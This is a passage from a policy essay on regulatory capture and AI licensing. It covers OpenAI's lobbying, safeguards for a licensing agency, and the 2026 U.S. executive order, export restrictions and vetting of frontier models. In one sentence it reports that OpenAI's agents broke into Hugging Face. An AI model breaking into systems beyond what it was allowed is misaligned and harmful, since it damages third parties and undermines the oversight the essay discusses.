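Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that capture by industry would lead to weak regulation or none, although public debate had focused on barriers to entry. They mentioned efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by broadening its exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold for the strictest rules. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them.

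Even so, most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement hard to meet, because critics have to say what good AI policy would look like before they can show that a company diverted it.

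The counts show how many experts thought of each channel, but they are weak evidence of how much any channel changed a law. Showing the experts a list probably prompted some of their answers. The interviews are still useful for deciding which channels to examine. The most common answers concern what officials hear and talk about, which a ban on gifts or on hiring former regulators would not change.

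### OpenAI's changing position

After Altman asked the Senate to require licenses in May 2023, critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out its competitors. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they served the accuser's own interests. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which was publishing open-weight models that a license might have blocked.

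OpenAI appears to have resisted strict rules in Europe. In June 2022, three of its staff met European Commission officials and expressed concern that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, a label that brings strict duties on transparency and human oversight. In a white paper that September, the company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," and objected to an amendment that might have put ChatGPT-like products in the high-risk category. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper and records of the meetings through freedom of information requests and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

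The European Parliament's June 2023 text left that amendment out and put lighter duties on the developers of powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI may not have caused the change, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar things. Some of OpenAI's requests were reasonable. It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and any licensing scheme has to deal with that problem. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

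The lobbying could be consistent with Altman's testimony, because the European duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the American license was for more powerful systems that did not exist yet. A company might take both positions because it sincerely feared future models, or because it wanted light rules for itself now and a barrier against others later.

By May 2025 Altman had turned against approval before release, telling senators that it would be "disastrous". In June 2026, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure, the company said that such government vetting should not be "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Late in 2026, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for standards. That call is compatible with both Altman's earlier support for approval before release and his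 later opposition, because a standard amounts to a license only if a developer must convince an official that it has met the standard before releasing a model.

The 2023 charge that OpenAI wanted licenses to keep rivals out fits this record poorly. That motive should have grown stronger as rivals caught up, yet OpenAI came to oppose licensing. The company may have had more to lose from delays by 2025, but if self-interest explains both asking for a license and opposing one, it doesn't help predict what OpenAI will do next. The charge also fails Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since Congress never passed a licensing law.

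OpenAI asked for strict duties when the details were still open, but for lighter ones when it was responding to a specific legal text. If OpenAI ever captured a licensing agency, the result would more likely be an easy licensing test than high barriers to entry.

### Safeguards against capture

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have relied on conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. Such rules address one route to regulatory capture but can make another worse. If officials couldn't work for a developer for, say, two years after leaving the agency, they would have less reason to please a future employer. But fewer experts would join the agency, so it would depend more on what developers told it.

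Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and giving AI researchers funding that doesn't depend on the industry. They also want more transparency, stricter ethics requirements, procedural safeguards, and for civil society groups to have better access to policymakers. These recommendations match what the interviewees described, since an official with independent advisers can notice when a company has left something out.

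AI regulators struggle to hire people with that expertise because companies pay more, von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. The usual substitutes all have drawbacks. Borrowing staff from companies brings back the revolving door between regulators and industry. Supervised trials of new products teach regulators a lot but may favor the companies that take part. Advisory councils bring in more views, but whoever chooses the members may influence which views are heard.

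California's SB 53 offers a partial way around this. According to Singer and colleagues, the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and has government bodies verify their claims. Verifying a claim generally takes less expertise than producing it, but a licensing agency would also have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and a developer's staff could easily know more about that than the agency's officials.

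The most useful safeguard may be a standard that the agency publishes before anyone applies. An official who wanted to favor one company would then have to depart from the standard publicly. Written reasons for each decision would also make favoritism easier to see. They would matter most for approvals, because a refused developer will complain, while nobody speaks for the people a lax approval puts at risk. A law could let outside groups challenge approvals in court and let developers challenge refusals.

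None of this would stop developers from lobbying for an easy standard at the outset. Other groups also have something to gain from influencing the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others. A medical association might press the agency to refuse models that give good medical advice and describe its request as a safety measure.

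### American approvals since June 2026

Stigler noted that the state can also single out an industry and use it for its own purposes. Carpenter and Moss's definition doesn't cover this, because the state, not the industry, is diverting the policy. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that if the White House vetted models before release, it could extract concessions from developers, because they would need its approval to earn revenue from those models. A president might start by asking for safety tests and later ask that models give friendlier answers about politics.

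President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be covered. The government would get access to covered models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Under Section 3(c), quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security observed that a president couldn't lawfully impose such a system without a statute to rely on.

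Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic." Anthropic took both models off the market until July 1.

The legal basis was doubtful. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, these rules are a strained fit, partly because the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model parameters.

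Lee (2026) recalls in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that observers wondered whether the government had singled out Anthropic. A partial answer came on June 26, when OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted.

In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported.

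### Who had to prove what

An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The progressive Center for American Progress agreed, and so did the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described it as involuntary preapproval. No developer legally needed a license, though. OpenAI could presumably have refused the government's request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone, but Anthropic had lost two models two weeks earlier, which must have made refusing hard.

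| Episode | What the developer needed | Who bore the burden of proof | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Nothing, since taking part was voluntary | Nobody | A classified benchmark for which models count, with no stated test for release |
| Anthropic's models, June 12 to July 1 | An end to the export restrictions | Anthropic, in practice | None made public |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Government vetting of its first customers | OpenAI, in practice | None made public |
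| August framework | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In both cases that affected a real model, the public couldn't use it while its safety was in doubt, as would happen under a license. But a licensing law would normally tell developers what they had to show. Anthropic and OpenAI had to satisfy officials without any published standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the models came back because new evidence showed they were safe or because the officials changed their minds. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He said the current administration lacked the experts it needed because it had earlier dismissed the risks and hadn't hired them.

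The government did have a serious reason to act. Its stated concern was security, especially what these models could do in a cyberattack. Fears about hacking were plausible, since within weeks OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An administration that believed a model was dangerous could hardly wait for Congress to pass a law. Withdrawing a model for nineteen days is also a fairly small loss to the public if the model has a real chance of doing great harm, though it may be a large loss for the developer.

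Critics sometimes understate the case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret. Publishing it could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The NYU Stern center considers the benchmark a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order provided, because it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the deadlines and who makes the decision. One critic, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, called it "egregious" to classify how the system works, since most employees of AI companies have no security clearance and couldn't learn the rules that applied to them.

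Some critics suspected that officials were not just incompetent but had used the export rules to hurt a company they disliked, a suspicion aired on Transformer. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military uses of Claude, and had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer itself said the government had created "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. Even so, Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

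As with a charge of capture, a motive isn't enough to prove this suspicion. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against it, because they show that Anthropic was not the only target. But Anthropic got a compulsory order, while OpenAI got a request. That may be because Anthropic's model was already on the market, or because the administration got on better with OpenAI. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated the two companies alike.

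A developer can't easily get a court to settle the matter either. Just Security expected judges to block any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute, but a full lawsuit would probably take much longer than nineteen days. A company might also hesitate to sue officials who will soon review its next model.

A licensing statute could fix some of this. It could require a published standard, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge, with secret evidence if necessary. It could also set a deadline for each decision, as long as a missed deadline led to a hearing and did not count as approval. If the law had required these things in June, the government could still have held back all three models, but it would have had to explain why.

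Whom the agency should answer to is a harder question. If the president can fire its head at will, the White House can use approvals to reward friends and punish critics. An independent agency would be better protected from that, but Carpenter and Moss observe that rules often weaken inside agencies that have drifted from the legislature's control. Congress could reduce both dangers by having one body run the tests and another make the final decision. A developer or president who wanted a particular result would then have to influence both, or persuade the second to overrule published test results.
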